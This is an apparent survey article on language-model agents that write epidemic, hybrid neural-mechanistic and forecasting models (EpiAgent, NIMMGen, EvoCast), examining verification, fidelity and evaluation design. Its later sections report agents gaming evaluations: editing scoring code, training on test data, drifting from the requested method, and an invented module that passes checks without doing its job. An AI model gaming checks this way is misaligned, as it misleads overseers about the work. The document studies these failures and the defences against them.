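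The unguided winner predicts familiar patterns well, but it doesn't follow the wiring and its mechanism is wrong. Whether a judge can detect this depends on what it has to compare the program with. If somebody submitted the program as an implementation of the guided description, a competent judge could reject it from the last step alone, where the middle neurons depend on their own past. With only the unguided prompt, the judge would find the required inputs and outputs and have little basis for an objection, because the request for causal rules doesn't specify any structure to look for in the code.

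The Jaxley program falls in between. A judge can see the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and the learned correction, but it needs a rule about whether the correction is allowed. Measuring how much of the forecast comes from the correction requires running the program without it.

Running a program can also test more directly whether it follows its specification. If the specification lists which connections are absent, the connectivity table can be checked against that list without knowing the true circuit. A clearly non-zero entry for an absent connection means the program departs from the specification, however the code is written. Zeros in the right places still can't confirm that the specification is true of the animal. To test that, researchers would have to stimulate or silence chosen neurons in a living fish and check whether the others respond as the program predicts.

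## EpiAgent and NIMMGen: agents that build mechanistic models

The guided zebrafish search recovered the right connections largely because its prompt described the wiring before Gemini wrote any code. Epidemiologists seldom know a disease's exact mechanism, but they know which structures are plausible. Two systems from February 2026, by overlapping teams at the University of Virginia, use this knowledge to restrict what an agent can build. In EpiAgent, a language model draws the structure of an epidemic model, and the system checks the drawing before another model writes the program. In NIMMGen, an agent writes equations whose parameters come from a neural network.

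For epidemics, both systems build compartmental models. These divide a population into groups, such as susceptible and infectious people, and use equations to describe how people move between groups.

### From a written scenario to a simulator

EpiAgent starts from a scenario, a description in ordinary English of a disease, a population and the policies in force. Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, have a language model turn it into a flow graph, in which each node is a compartment and each arrow is a permitted move. A small example is

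$$S \xrightarrow{\ \beta\ } E \xrightarrow{\ \sigma\ } I \xrightarrow{\ \gamma\ } R.$$

Susceptible people (S) become exposed (E), meaning infected but not yet infectious. They then become infectious (I) and recover (R). The rates β, σ and γ control the speed of each transition.

Before drawing the graph, EpiAgent retrieves relevant passages from epidemiology textbooks and adds them to the prompt. Without these passages, the language model tended to draw the simplest standard graph and leave out mechanisms that the scenario required, such as waning immunity. It needed about 20% fewer rounds of correction when it had the passages.

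A verifier then checks the graph and, if it finds an error, sends the graph back with an explanation. Suppose the graph has an extra arrow from S to R, so that people recover without being infected. Adding up the compartments would not reveal the error, because the total population stays correct. To catch it, the verifier needs a rule about how diseases work, such as that people can recover only after being infected.

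Once the graph passes, a second language model translates it into equations and fills in a code template:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \quad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \sigma E, \quad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I, \quad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Take a town of 1,000 people with 900 susceptible, 40 exposed, 50 infectious and 10 recovered, and let β = 0.4, σ = 0.25 and γ = 0.2 per day. In one day, 18 people become exposed, 10 become infectious and 10 recover. The new counts are 882, 48, 50 and 20, which still add up to 1,000. Now suppose the code contains this mistake:

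```python
recovered = gamma * I
I = I + sigma * E        # should also subtract recovered
R = R + recovered
```

The infectious count rises to 60, and the town has 1,010 people. An arrow in a graph always has a start and an end, so this error can only arise when the graph is translated into a program. EpiAgent therefore checks the program as well as the graph. The four rates of change should sum to zero, but here they sum to γI, or 10 people a day.

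An optimiser that the agent cannot alter then fits the parameters to observed infections and deaths, and to their weekly changes. The scenarios share their disease parameters unless the specification gives them different ones, so differences between scenarios should come from the modelled mechanism, not from separate fitting.

Finally, EpiAgent checks that no compartment in the fitted simulator goes negative, that the population stays constant apart from deaths, and that cumulative deaths never fall. Another module checks whether the scenarios differ in the expected ways. If any check fails, EpiAgent sends a written diagnosis back to the language model for the next attempt.

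### Rules, language models and the people behind them

The checks combine fixed rules with a language model's judgement. The rules include a list of forbidden arrows, such as those that let people leave the dead compartment or become infectious without first being exposed. If a graph satisfies the rules, a language model checks whether it fits the scenario and whether each arrow has an epidemiological justification. Datta and colleagues call the later checks "automated LLM-driven modules" and run them on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. They don't make clear which checks ordinary code performs. This matters because a few lines of code can reliably add up the compartments, while a language model that only reads the program might miss an error in the total.

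One of the published examples contains such a miss. Datta and colleagues deliberately avoid forcing parameters to be positive, because they take a fitted recovery rate below zero as a sign that the model's structure is wrong and needs revision. But a verification log in the preprint contains the comment "already enforced by squaring" about negative rates, which apparently means that the program squares each parameter. The verifier treated this as compliance, even though squaring makes a negative rate impossible and so prevents the warning from ever appearing.

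A second log covers a graph for scenarios with a 65% effective vaccine. The verifier noted that vaccinated people in the graph could not catch the disease while their protection lasted, and that the graph had no hospital compartment although the scenarios required hospitalisation estimates. It called these acceptable simplifications and ruled the graph valid. A program could still handle both correctly, for example by moving only 65% of vaccinated people into the protected compartment and calculating hospitalisations separately. The verdict is therefore defensible only if somebody later checks that the code does so.

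The rule against direct infection of vaccinated people is questionable. The preprint lists an arrow from vaccinated to exposed among the invalid structures that appear without verification, but modellers commonly use this arrow for a vaccine that lowers the risk of infection but doesn't eliminate it. A verifier with this rule could reject a faithful implementation.

Datta and colleagues say they inspected the model structures in their ablation study. They don't say how many people inspected each structure or whether those people agreed, and they report no review by outside epidemiologists.

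### Tests on COVID-19 scenarios

The main test uses the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. Unlike teams in the forecast hubs, its teams project what would happen under stated assumptions. In a round described by the Scenario Modeling Hub (2024), nine teams projected the next 52 weeks under six scenarios, which combined two rates of immune escape (new variants partly evading existing immunity) with three levels of booster uptake.

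Researchers cannot simply score such projections against later data, because a scenario's assumptions may not come true. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* reports that the teams' projections diverged from what happened, possibly because of new variants, but that the estimated benefit of vaccination persisted across the immune-escape scenarios. A scenario model is useful mainly for comparing scenarios, and those comparisons depend heavily on the model's structure.

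Datta and colleagues describe an archive of 19 rounds, but their detailed results come from one with the same kind of six-scenario design. The validation log gives these final deaths for one generated simulator, in the program's own units:

| Booster policy | Low immune escape | High immune escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| People aged 65 and over | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Everyone eligible | 0.065 | 0.14 |

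Deaths fall with more vaccination and rise with more immune escape, so the simulator passes. This check can catch a missing mechanism or a sign error, but it is a weak test of the projections. Boosters for everyone cut deaths by about 70% in this table, but the simulator would also have passed with a 5% cut. Comparing the size of the effect with the hub teams' projections would be more informative.

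The fit to data is easier to measure. The main results table compares three versions of EpiAgent's own simulators by root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error:

| Parameters | Average over states | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over time | 0.0055 | 0.309 |
| Transmission and recovery rates vary | 0.0011 | 0.050 |
| Set with a neural network | 0.0008 | 0.027 |

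Letting two rates vary over time removed most of the error, and the neural network removed about half of the remaining nationwide error. EpiAgent uses constant parameters by default because they are easier to interpret. The paper also compares EpiAgent with general-purpose agents and with single prompts to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that simpler models are good enough to plan and write the code inside EpiAgent.

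### How much did verification help?

Datta and colleagues report that incorrect flow graphs led to incorrect projections in over 87% of cases. This supports checking the graph, but it does not measure the share of graphs that verification corrected. Measuring that would require the number of invalid graphs with and without the verifier, and the ablation gives neither. EpiAgent also revises each graph until the verifier accepts it, so every graph that goes forward is valid by the verifier's standard. Only a separate check by experts could establish how many are actually valid.

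In the remaining cases, up to 13%, the graph was wrong but the projections looked right because flexible parameters partly compensated for the missing mechanism. These cases are the most relevant to implementation fidelity.

Datta and colleagues also tried generating code directly from the scenario, without the graph. The programs often had missing or duplicated compartments, or transitions from recovered to dead. One program fitted the data well even though it calculated deaths as a fraction of recoveries. They report no error rates for this comparison, so the benefit of the graph is plausible but unmeasured.

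In a second test, EpiAgent had to rebuild a published model of COVID-19 deaths. In that model, the risk to each age group depends on the season and on its contacts with every other age group, and mobility data represent how people changed their behaviour. The prompt already specified the order of the compartments, the formula for infection risk and which quantities to fit, so this tests translating a specification into code more than designing a model. The preprint describes data from four locations but plots results for three, where the median curves follow the main trends and the timing of the peaks. It does not report errors for this test or compare EpiAgent's code with the original. Running both programs with the same parameters would have tested the translation directly.

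### What an early commitment rules out

EpiAgent's design makes some substitutions much harder. ERA could replace a graph neural network with boosted trees because the task only required a function that returned forecasts. EpiAgent's program must contain the compartments and flows of an approved graph, so a call to a boosted-tree library would be easy to spot.

These constraints also narrow the search. The rule that everyone must pass through the exposed compartment excludes the classic SIR model, in which susceptible people become infectious directly, even though that model is often good enough when the latent period is short. An autoregression or a seasonal baseline cannot be written as a flow graph, so EpiAgent could not have produced ERA's best COVID-19 program, which combined a renewal equation with a climate baseline. The narrower search could make submissions to a forecast hub less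 accurate, but it hardly matters for comparing vaccination policies, where a pure forecasting method would be little use.

The early check also cannot correct a misreading of the scenario that the verifier shares. If both language models take "65% effective" to mean full protection, the graph passes, and code that follows the graph exactly can still depart from the specification. An auditor should compare the final program with the original text as well as with the approved graph.

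### NIMMGen's benchmark for hybrid models

In *NIMMGen*, Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026) study models in which a neural network supplies the parameters of mechanistic equations. They argue that earlier tests of language models on this task were too easy. For example, HDTwinGen, a system from 2024, was tested on data in which every variable in the modelled system was observed, but epidemic surveillance typically counts reported infections and not how many people are susceptible or exposed.

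In the new benchmark, the network reads past data D and sets the parameters θ for each location l and time t. The equations then turn these parameters into a simulated epidemic:

$$\theta_{l,t} = f^{\mathrm{NN}}(D)_{l,t}, \qquad \hat{y} = f^{\mathrm{mech}}(\theta).$$

For influenza, θ contains eight numbers, including rates of transmission, recovery and death. The agent writes only the equations in "mechanistic mode", where the network is ready-made, but writes both the equations and the network in "hybrid mode".

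The benchmark has nine datasets in three fields. Four cover infectious disease: COVID-19 in Bogotá and Medellín, influenza in 51 US locations, and infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, at 644 healthcare facilities in Virginia. Three contain simulated lung tumours under different treatments, and two contain strength measurements for metal alloys.

On the epidemic data, earlier methods had high errors, and many of their programs crashed, including 12 of the 20 that GPT-4.1 wrote for Bogotá in hybrid mode from a single prompt. Other programs ran normally but made no epidemiological sense. For example, one used a rate as if it were a number of people. With 500 infectious people and a daily rate of 0.1, a program should move 50 people a day, but one with this error moves 0.1.

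In another example, the program checked whether the compartments added up to more than the population and, if so, subtracted the excess from the compartments for living people. Guan and colleagues object that this correction left out deaths. It can also hide the error in the earlier example. If faulty equations turn 1,000 people into 1,010, the program removes ten, and the total then passes a check.

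### How NIMMGen searches

In the February version, a modelling agent writes a program from the task description, the best earlier programs and a record of past crashes. A verification agent, which is a language model with a checklist, converts the code back into differential equations and judges whether they make physical sense and match the description. If the program passes, an optimiser trains the network, and a reflection agent reads the results and proposes changes. This cycle runs for 40 rounds by default.

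Guan and colleagues say that the verifier filtered out many nonsensical programs, but they don't count them or estimate how many it missed. In mechanistic mode, the RMSE of influenza forecasts was 4.8 with the verifier and 8.5 without it. In hybrid mode, it was 21.8 with the verifier and 19.3 without it, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Forecast error is the wrong measure of the verifier's success, as it is for the judge in Google's search.

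A later version of the paper uses a tree search, as ERA does, so that several structures can develop side by side. The published example for influenza starts from the SEIR structure with deaths added:

| Depth | Best refinement at this depth | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting model | 17.03 | 11.79 |
| 2 | Infections arriving from outside | 8.95 | 11.63 |
| 3 | A running total of infections | 7.68 | 8.25 |
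| 4 | A hospital compartment, on another branch | 8.89 | 9.06 |
| 5 | Hospital death rates that differ by state | 6.23 | 8.27 |
| 6 | Further additions | 7.54 | 7.97 |

The search selects the model at depth 5, which came from a branch that looked worse at depth 4. This is a good reason to develop more than one branch. Adding outside infections roughly halved the validation error but barely changed the test error, so the test results give weaker support to Guan and colleagues' suggestion that these infections were essential to explaining the influenza data. The selected model also did no better on the test data than the simpler one at depth 3.

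The improvement at depth 3 is odd because a compartment that only keeps a running total doesn't affect who infects whom, so it should not change the simulated epidemic. The program may have started to output new infections instead of current ones, or the network may have trained better that time. Either way, the label on the refinement probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Results in three fields

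These are the February version's RMSEs on the epidemic data. The first column gives the error of the better of two ordinary neural networks that forecast without equations. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Neural network alone | HDTwinGen, mechanistic mode | NIMMGen, mechanistic mode | NIMMGen, hybrid mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Bogotá | 634 | 339 | 334 | 430 |
| COVID-19, Medellín | 552 | 653 | 524 | 563 |
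| Influenza, US | 30.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| MRSA, Virginia | 127.5 | 93.2 | 39.8 | 69.2 |

NIMMGen in mechanistic mode has the lowest error in every row. Its lead over HDTwinGen in Bogotá is negligible, since NIMMGen's own result there varied by about 155 between runs, but its lead for MRSA is convincing. When the agent also wrote the network, the forecasts were worse on all four datasets, and in Medellín they were slightly worse than those of a plain neural network.

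We can't infer much from these results about how NIMMGen would do in a forecast hub. The models used fully revised data, as ERA's did in its replayed season, and produced single numbers instead of quantiles. The influenza test weeks run from late January to mid-April 2021, when COVID-19 precautions had almost eliminated seasonal influenza in the United States. A forecast that repeated the last value might have done well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

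The February version also describes no separate validation period. The agents receive the error over the forecast weeks as feedback, and the same error determines which programs are kept, so the reported scores may overstate the accuracy of any method that gets 40 attempts. The later version reports validation and test errors separately.

On the simulated tumours, NIMMGen's error was 0.08 with chemotherapy, compared with 1.23 for HDTwinGen, and 0.06 with chemotherapy and radiotherapy, compared with 0.78. Without treatment, the two methods had similar errors, at 1.41 and 1.69. Because the tumour data are simulated, the true equations are known, and the team could have compared mechanisms as the zebrafish study did, but it reports only prediction errors. On the two alloy datasets, one of which has only 29 alloys, NIMMGen's errors were 23% and 35% lower than those of a neural network alone.

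### Can the network do the equations' work?

A neural network that sets the transmission rate afresh each week has a great deal of freedom. In the SEIR model, new infections equal β_t S_t I_t / N, so

$$\beta_t = \frac{N \times \text{new infections}_t}{S_t\, I_t}.$$

As long as S and I stay above zero, some sequence of β values will reproduce almost any epidemic curve exactly, even if the rest of the model is wrong. Suppose the specification says that people are infectious for five days, and 100 people catch the disease each day in a large, mostly susceptible population. There are then 500 infectious people, and β is 0.2. A program that mistakenly uses ten days has 1,000 infectious people, and the network compensates by setting β to 0.1. Both programs give 100 new infections a day. If health officials then isolate everyone after their fifth day of infection, the faulty program predicts that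 new infections will immediately halve, although the policy would change nothing.

In the influenza data, the network sets eight parameters for each of 51 locations in each of 191 weeks, giving 77,928 values to fit 9,741 observations. The values are not independent, because one network produces them all, but they could still easily mask a structural error. The network also sets the parameters for the weeks being forecast, so it largely determines whether predicted transmission rises or falls.

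The forecast still depends partly on the transmission equation, unlike in the ERA hybrids that used R_t only as an input to a machine-learning model. Guan and colleagues reduced the transmission rate in the best model for Bogotá from day 270 onwards, to imitate social distancing, and larger reductions led to lower peaks and fewer cases. But the faulty ten-day program above would pass this test too.

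Better evidence comes from one baseline, a hand-written epidemic model that uses the same type of network as NIMMGen's mechanistic mode. Its RMSE for influenza was 117.9, compared with 4.8 for NIMMGen. If the network could compensate for any choice of equations, the two errors should have been much closer.

It is less clear that NIMMGen's advantage came from a better account of how influenza spreads. In the run described in the February version, the error fell from about 17 to 6 in a single revision. That revision made infection risk non-linear, which is a change to the mechanism. It also constrained the parameters, switched the output to newly reported cases, and added a smoothing step with its own learned weights. Nobody tested the four changes separately. A hybrid model's specification should list where learned components may appear, because the agent can also add them to the mechanistic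 part. To measure how much each part contributes, researchers could hold the network's parameters constant, and then retrain the network with deliberately wrong equations. If the error barely rises with the wrong equations, most of the model's accuracy comes from the network.

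## EvoCast: fixed programs decide what counts as an improvement

EpiAgent and NIMMGen both use language models to check some of the work of other language models. EvoCast, a system from October 2026, leaves the final decisions to ordinary programs. It improves neural networks for forecasting by editing their source code. Language models propose and write each change, while fixed code checks which files they edited, measures the forecast error and decides whether to keep the change. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this division of work "cognition-authority separation".

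ERA's language model didn't score its own programs either, but it could rewrite a whole forecasting program at every step. EvoCast starts from a published model and changes one part at a time. *ADMET-EvO* (2026), a system that builds toxicity models, divides the work similarly. A language model chooses the next experiment, and deterministic code decides what the result supports.

### Choosing a baseline and taking it apart

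EvoCast first fixes the dataset, the split into training, validation and test periods, the forecast horizon, the error measure, the training budget and the number of rounds. It then runs candidates from a pool of 52 existing architectures under these conditions and uses the best one as its baseline.

Next, it runs ablations on the baseline, removing one part at a time. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the baseline is PatchMLP, a network that divides the history into short segments. One ablation removes the moving average that separates trend from seasonal variation. Another removes a step that rescales each history by its own mean and spread. A language model chooses which parts to remove and writes the reduced versions, and the fixed evaluator scores them.

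| Error after removing a part | Label | Advice for later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly higher | Essential | Keep its function and modify it with care |
| Clearly lower | Harmful or redundant | Replace or restructure it first |
| Almost the same | Weak or uncertain | Keep it as a possible target |

If a reduced version crashes, EvoCast does not count the crash as evidence for or against the removed part. An earlier agent, *MLE-STAR* (2025), also used ablations, but to find the code block that most affected performance and then refine it.

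Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job. Suppose a model with an error of 0.20 has two parts that each capture the weekly cycle. Removing either one raises the error only to 0.21 because the other still captures the cycle, while removing both would raise it to 0.35. EvoCast would label each part "weak or uncertain", although the model depends heavily on having one of them.

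### One round of changes

A language model acting as planner receives dataset statistics, the ablation labels, the current best model's code and the history of earlier rounds. It proposes one change, with a hypothesis and the region of code to edit. Its prompt rules out any change to the data or training settings, as well as minor adjustments such as changing only an activation function.

A second language model, the builder, writes complete replacements for the permitted files. Its prompt includes instructions to connect the new part to the code path that produces the forecast and to supply short evidence that the forecasting model calls it.

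Fixed programs then check that the builder edited only permitted files. The builder may not change the data loader, the split, the metric, the training schedule or the promotion rule. If the candidate passes, the evaluator trains and scores it. If the candidate crashes, the builder receives the error report and has up to three attempts to repair the code without changing the idea.

To replace the current best model, a candidate must beat it over several random seeds. A seed determines random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights, so the same code can produce different errors. Suppose the current best model has an average error of 0.180. A candidate that scores 0.176 on its first run, then 0.183 and 0.184 with other seeds, averages 0.181, so it should not replace the current best. Xu and colleagues don't report how many seeds the rule uses or how large the improvement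 must be.

Each round ends in one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Effect on later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The error fell reliably across seeds | The next round starts from this model |
| Rejected | The program ran but brought no improvement | The planner should avoid the same mechanism |
| Unstable | The error fell in one run but not reliably | The result is a weak clue, and the old model stays |
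| Failed | The program still didn't work after the repairs | The planner learns about a coding problem, not about the idea |

It is sensible to keep failures separate from rejections, because a crash doesn't show whether an idea would improve the forecasts. But EvoCast has no outcome for a program that runs without errors but doesn't implement the requested idea. Suppose the planner asks for a memory of the same hour in earlier weeks, and the builder writes a simpler module that forecasts badly. EvoCast will record a rejection, and later rounds will avoid weekly memory even though EvoCast never tested it.

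### Implementing a given idea

Xu and colleagues tested separately whether agents could turn a written idea into working code. They used ten forecasting architectures and wrote one idea for each at three levels of difficulty, which makes 30 tasks:

- Level 1 changes something inside an existing module, such as its activation function.
- Level 2 connects existing modules in a new way, for example by blending the output of a decomposition step into the final forecasting layer.
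- Level 3 adds a new module or reorganises the main path, for example with a router that controls how variables interact.

Every method received the same code and idea, had the same editing limits, and used the same language model, MiniMax-M3. Direct Independent Edit makes one attempt with no feedback. mini-SWE-agent repeatedly edits and runs the code, and AIDE searches over alternative programs. R&D-Agent has separate roles for research and coding, while AutoResearch cycles through proposing, implementing and validating.

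"Success" means the program passed a short build and test run, not that it forecast well. "Fidelity" is the share of evaluated programs that implemented the idea. "Repair" is the share of tasks eligible for repair that the method fixed.

| Method | Success | Fidelity | Repair | Successful and faithful, of 30 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Independent Edit | 10/30 | 90.0% | – | 9 | $0.004 |
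| mini-SWE-agent | 27/30 | 92.6% | 27/30 | 25 | $0.021 |
| AIDE | 25/30 | 96.0% | 6/11 | 24 | $0.036 |
| R&D-Agent | 14/30 | 100% | 12/28 | 14 | $0.031 |
| AutoResearch | 26/30 | 96.2% | 4/8 | 25 | $0.033 |
| EvoCast | 29/30 | 100% | 22/23 | 29 | $0.014 |

The fifth column is calculated from the published rates, assuming that only successful programs received a fidelity score. This assumption fits all six percentages.

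EvoCast did best, failing only once, at level 3. The repair counts imply that only seven of its programs passed at the first attempt, compared with ten for Direct Independent Edit and 22 for AutoResearch, so most of its successes came from repairing code after feedback. More of its first attempts may have failed because it faced stricter checks.

The fidelity scores are much harder to interpret, because Xu and colleagues don't say whether a person, a language model or a program assigned them. They give no scoring criteria and mention no human check, and the README of the public *EvoCast* repository doesn't explain the scores either. If a language model assigned them, a perfect score could partly reflect mismatches the model missed.

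Even if every score is correct, the differences in fidelity are small. The percentages imply five mismatches among 131 successful programs, including two from mini-SWE-agent and none from EvoCast. If two mismatches were distributed at random among these two methods' 56 programs, both would be in mini-SWE-agent's programs about 23% of the time. EvoCast's lack of mismatches in 29 programs is also compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 10%.

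This test also required only that a program run, whereas a full search can reward substitutions that lower the forecast error. Xu and colleagues report no fidelity scores for the programs from EvoCast's full searches.

### Forecasts on three real tasks

The full system forecast air quality in an Italian city, pedestrian counts in Melbourne and electricity use at a South Korean steel plant. Each agent had up to 20 rounds of formal improvement. The table gives mean squared errors on normalised data, so lower is better:

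| Task | Baseline | EvoCast | AIDE | R&D-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.4665 | 0.4570 | 0.5309 | 0.5897 |
| Pedestrians | 0.1852 | 0.1628 | 0.1728 | 0.1833 |
| Steel plant | 0.3057 | 0.2792 | 0.4112 | 0.7244 |

EvoCast reduced the baseline's error by 2.0%, 12.1% and 8.7%, for less than a dollar per task in language-model fees. It also had a lower squared error than every ready-made forecasting model in the comparison. However, AIDE had a lower mean absolute error on the pedestrian data, at 0.2070 against EvoCast's 0.2242.

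Much of EvoCast's lead over the other agents came from its starting point. The unmodified baseline accounts for 87% of EvoCast's lead over AIDE on the air-quality data and 80% on the steel data. AIDE's final air-quality program was a linear regression with engineered features, and R&D-Agent's was an ensemble of recurrent networks. Both performed worse than the published model that EvoCast started from.

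The comparison also rests on one search per agent and task. To measure how much such searches vary, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of coding agent and language model 52 times each on the same task, predicting flight delays. Identical runs typically differed more than the averages of the six combinations did. When they compared only three runs of each combination, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. EvoCast's consistent results across three tasks are encouraging, but they don't establish a reliable ranking of the agents.

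The final test may also not have been independent of the search. Xu and colleagues report errors on the test period but describe no data held back until the search had ended. If the promotion rule also used the test period, the reported gains are probably too large. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using one set of hidden labels to guide their research agent's search, another to choose the winner and a third for the final test.

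Data from a later period is an even harder test. In the flight-delay study, the agents' models kept only about a third of their improvement when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored them on flights from the following year.

### Removing parts of EvoCast

Xu and colleagues then removed parts of EvoCast itself and repeated the pedestrian task:

| Removed part | Final error | Rounds with a score, of 20 | Cost |
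|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1626 | 18 | $0.78 |
| Dataset statistics | 0.1735 | 17 | $0.69 |
| Ablation of the baseline | 0.1735 | 15 | $1.47 |
| The planner's evidence | 0.1733 | 20 | $0.98 |
| Limits on which files the builder may edit | 0.1850 | 14 | $7.88 |
| Updates from later rounds | 0.1785 | 15 | $0.81 |

Without the ablations, EvoCast improved on the baseline by only about half as much as usual and cost nearly twice as much. This is some evidence that ablating the baseline helps. But the errors are averaged over three trainings of each final model, not over repeated searches, so luck in the search could explain part of the difference.

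Removing the editing limits had the largest effect. Without them, the language model read and edited files unrelated to its current idea and used 17 times as many tokens. It never produced a candidate good enough to promote, so the final error in that row is the baseline's. The limits evidently kept the agent focused, at least in this run.

This experiment doesn't measure how much EvoCast gains from protecting the evaluation, because the fixed evaluator and the promotion rule stayed in place throughout. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested this kind of protection directly on three machine-learning tasks. When agents could edit the evaluation code, they tried to do so in about half of episodes without being told to. Scoring with a protected copy stopped these edits from affecting the result. Atinafu and Cohen used small language models, but *CheatBench* (2026) finds that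 current frontier models are still highly prone to cheating.

Their scripted attacks also showed that a protected evaluator doesn't stop a program from training on the test data. Preventing this requires separate limits on which data the program can read.

Seeing the evaluator's source code can distort an agent's search even if the agent can't edit that code. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three agent systems on a signal-processing task with the evaluator's code either visible or hidden. Making the code visible raised the average score by 0.093 on the benchmark's own test cases, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. Two of the three systems did slightly worse on the new signals when they could see the code. EvoCast's rules, as Xu and colleagues describe them, restrict what the builder may edit, which doesn't address this problem.

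### Problems inside the permitted files

An agent can break the rules of a task even if it edits only the files it is allowed to edit. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 programs from the repeated runs either trained on the labelled evaluation data or computed features from the batch of flights they were scoring. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring programs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found them by tracing how each program used its data and then reading every suspicious case.

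A forecasting model could gain an unfair advantage from a batch in a similar way. The pedestrian task uses 168 hours of history to forecast the next 24, and its windows advance by one hour. The first window's input is hours 1 to 168, and its target is hours 169 to 192. The 25th window's input is hours 25 to 192, which includes the first window's entire target. If both windows are in the same batch, a module that shares information between windows could use that target in the first window's forecast, without any change to the data loader or the metric.

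Xu and colleagues say they excluded programs that used unavailable information from the formal comparison, but they don't explain how they identified those programs. EvoCast's final pedestrian model contains a module called "cross-window regime refinement". This may be something harmless, such as comparing segments of a single history, but confirming that would require reading the code.

Fixed rules also can't keep an agent to the method that a researcher asked for. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, let an agent edit one script while a locked program scored its combined forecasts of euro-area growth. The agent's task was to find a way of tuning peLASSO, a method that selects some forecasters and pulls their weights towards equality. The instructions told it not to combine peLASSO with other methods, but also encouraged it to combine near-misses if progress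 stalled. The table gives each run's error relative to a simple average of the forecasters, where a value below 1 is better than the average:

| Run | Where the search ended | Search period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stability selection and weights based on past performance | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | A ranking-based combination with bias correction | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | A tuned form of LASSO with an added blend | 0.808 | 1.089 |

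Run 3 stayed closest to the requested method and was the only run that did worse than the simple average in the later period. That period has only 36 quarters, so the ranking is uncertain. Run 2's gains came largely from a different method, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of tuning peLASSO. Shin acknowledges that the protocol "does not guarantee semantic compliance" and relies on a complete log to make departures from the requested method visible.

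The same limitation applies to EvoCast's modules. Here is an invented example of one that could pass all its fixed checks:

```python
class WeeklyMemory(nn.Module):        # "recalls the same hour last week"
    def __init__(self, horizon):
        super().__init__()
        self.offset = nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(horizon))

    def forward(self, history, forecast):
        return forecast + self.offset  # ignores the history
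```

The module is in a permitted file, returns the right number of values and contributes to the forecast. It may lower the error reliably, because it learns a fixed correction for each hour ahead. If the baseline's three-hour forecasts are usually five pedestrians too low, the module can add five. But it has no memory of last week. The planner's prompt forbids ideas that add only a bias term, as this module does, but that instruction applies to the proposed idea, not to the builder's code.

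An ordinary program could catch this mismatch by changing last week's value in `history` and checking the module's correction, which should change but here would stay the same. Disabling only this module and retraining would also measure its contribution separately from any other changes the builder may have made in the same file. However, somebody has to turn each description into a suitable test, and EvoCast's planner writes a new description every round.

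## Two audits of research agents: the Implementation Lottery and ABE-Ralph

EvoCast drops an idea when the one program written for it runs but brings no improvement. Two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution about such rejections. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *One Run Is Not an Idea*, had agents implement the same written ideas many times and measured how much the scores varied. They call this role of chance the "implementation lottery". Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, built an auditing system called ABE-Ralph, used it to reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning papers, and catalogued how the experiments departed from the originals.

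Very little of this work involves forecasting. Ning and colleagues used 31 classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits from a table of measurements, and three exploratory tasks on the properties of materials. None is a time-series forecast. Of ABE-Ralph's 30 papers, only those on Informer and Autoformer, two neural networks for long time series, are about forecasting. A separate test of 23 open-ended tasks includes six on forecasting. The failure rates therefore don't carry over to epidemic models, although some failures resemble the substitutions in ERA's programs.

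### One idea, many programs

In the study by Ning and colleagues, each idea is written on a card that lists the mechanism, the properties every program must have, the choices left to the programmer, the expected result, and what would count as evidence against the idea. One card specifies early stopping in a boosted-tree model. The program must hold back some training data, stop adding trees when the score on that data no longer improves, and keep the best version. The programmer can decide how much data to hold back and how long to wait before stopping. Adding a new form of regularisation would violate the card because that is a different mechanism.

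The team froze the cards before any coding began and gave each one to two kinds of executor. The "bounded" executor is a short scripted process, with at most four language-model calls and two repairs in the first audit. The "agentic" executor is a coding agent that reads and edits files over a longer session. Every attempt started in a fresh session, so the agent could not reuse its earlier code. The team then ran each working program three times, with the same code and different random seeds.

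This design separates three sources of variation. For one executor, the score of idea i on task s, in implementation j and run k, is

$$Y_{sijk} = \mu + A_s + I_{si} + M_{sij} + R_{sijk}.$$

A is the effect of the task, I the effect of the idea, M the effect of how the agent happened to write the code, and R the effect of the random seed. The main estimate is the idea's share of the variation within a task, called the intraclass correlation (ICC):

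$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_M^2+\sigma_R^2}.$$

If the three variances are 6, 3 and 1, the ICC is 0.6. At 1, any single program would represent its idea perfectly.

The study grew in three stages, with four cards per task throughout. An assignment is one request to implement one card.

| Stage | Tasks | Programs per card and executor | New assignments | ICC, Bounded | ICC, Agentic |
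|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 13 | 3 | 312 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Second cohort | 12 new | 8 | 768 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Follow-up | The same 12 and 6 new | 5 to choose an idea, 12 to check the choice | 1,968 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

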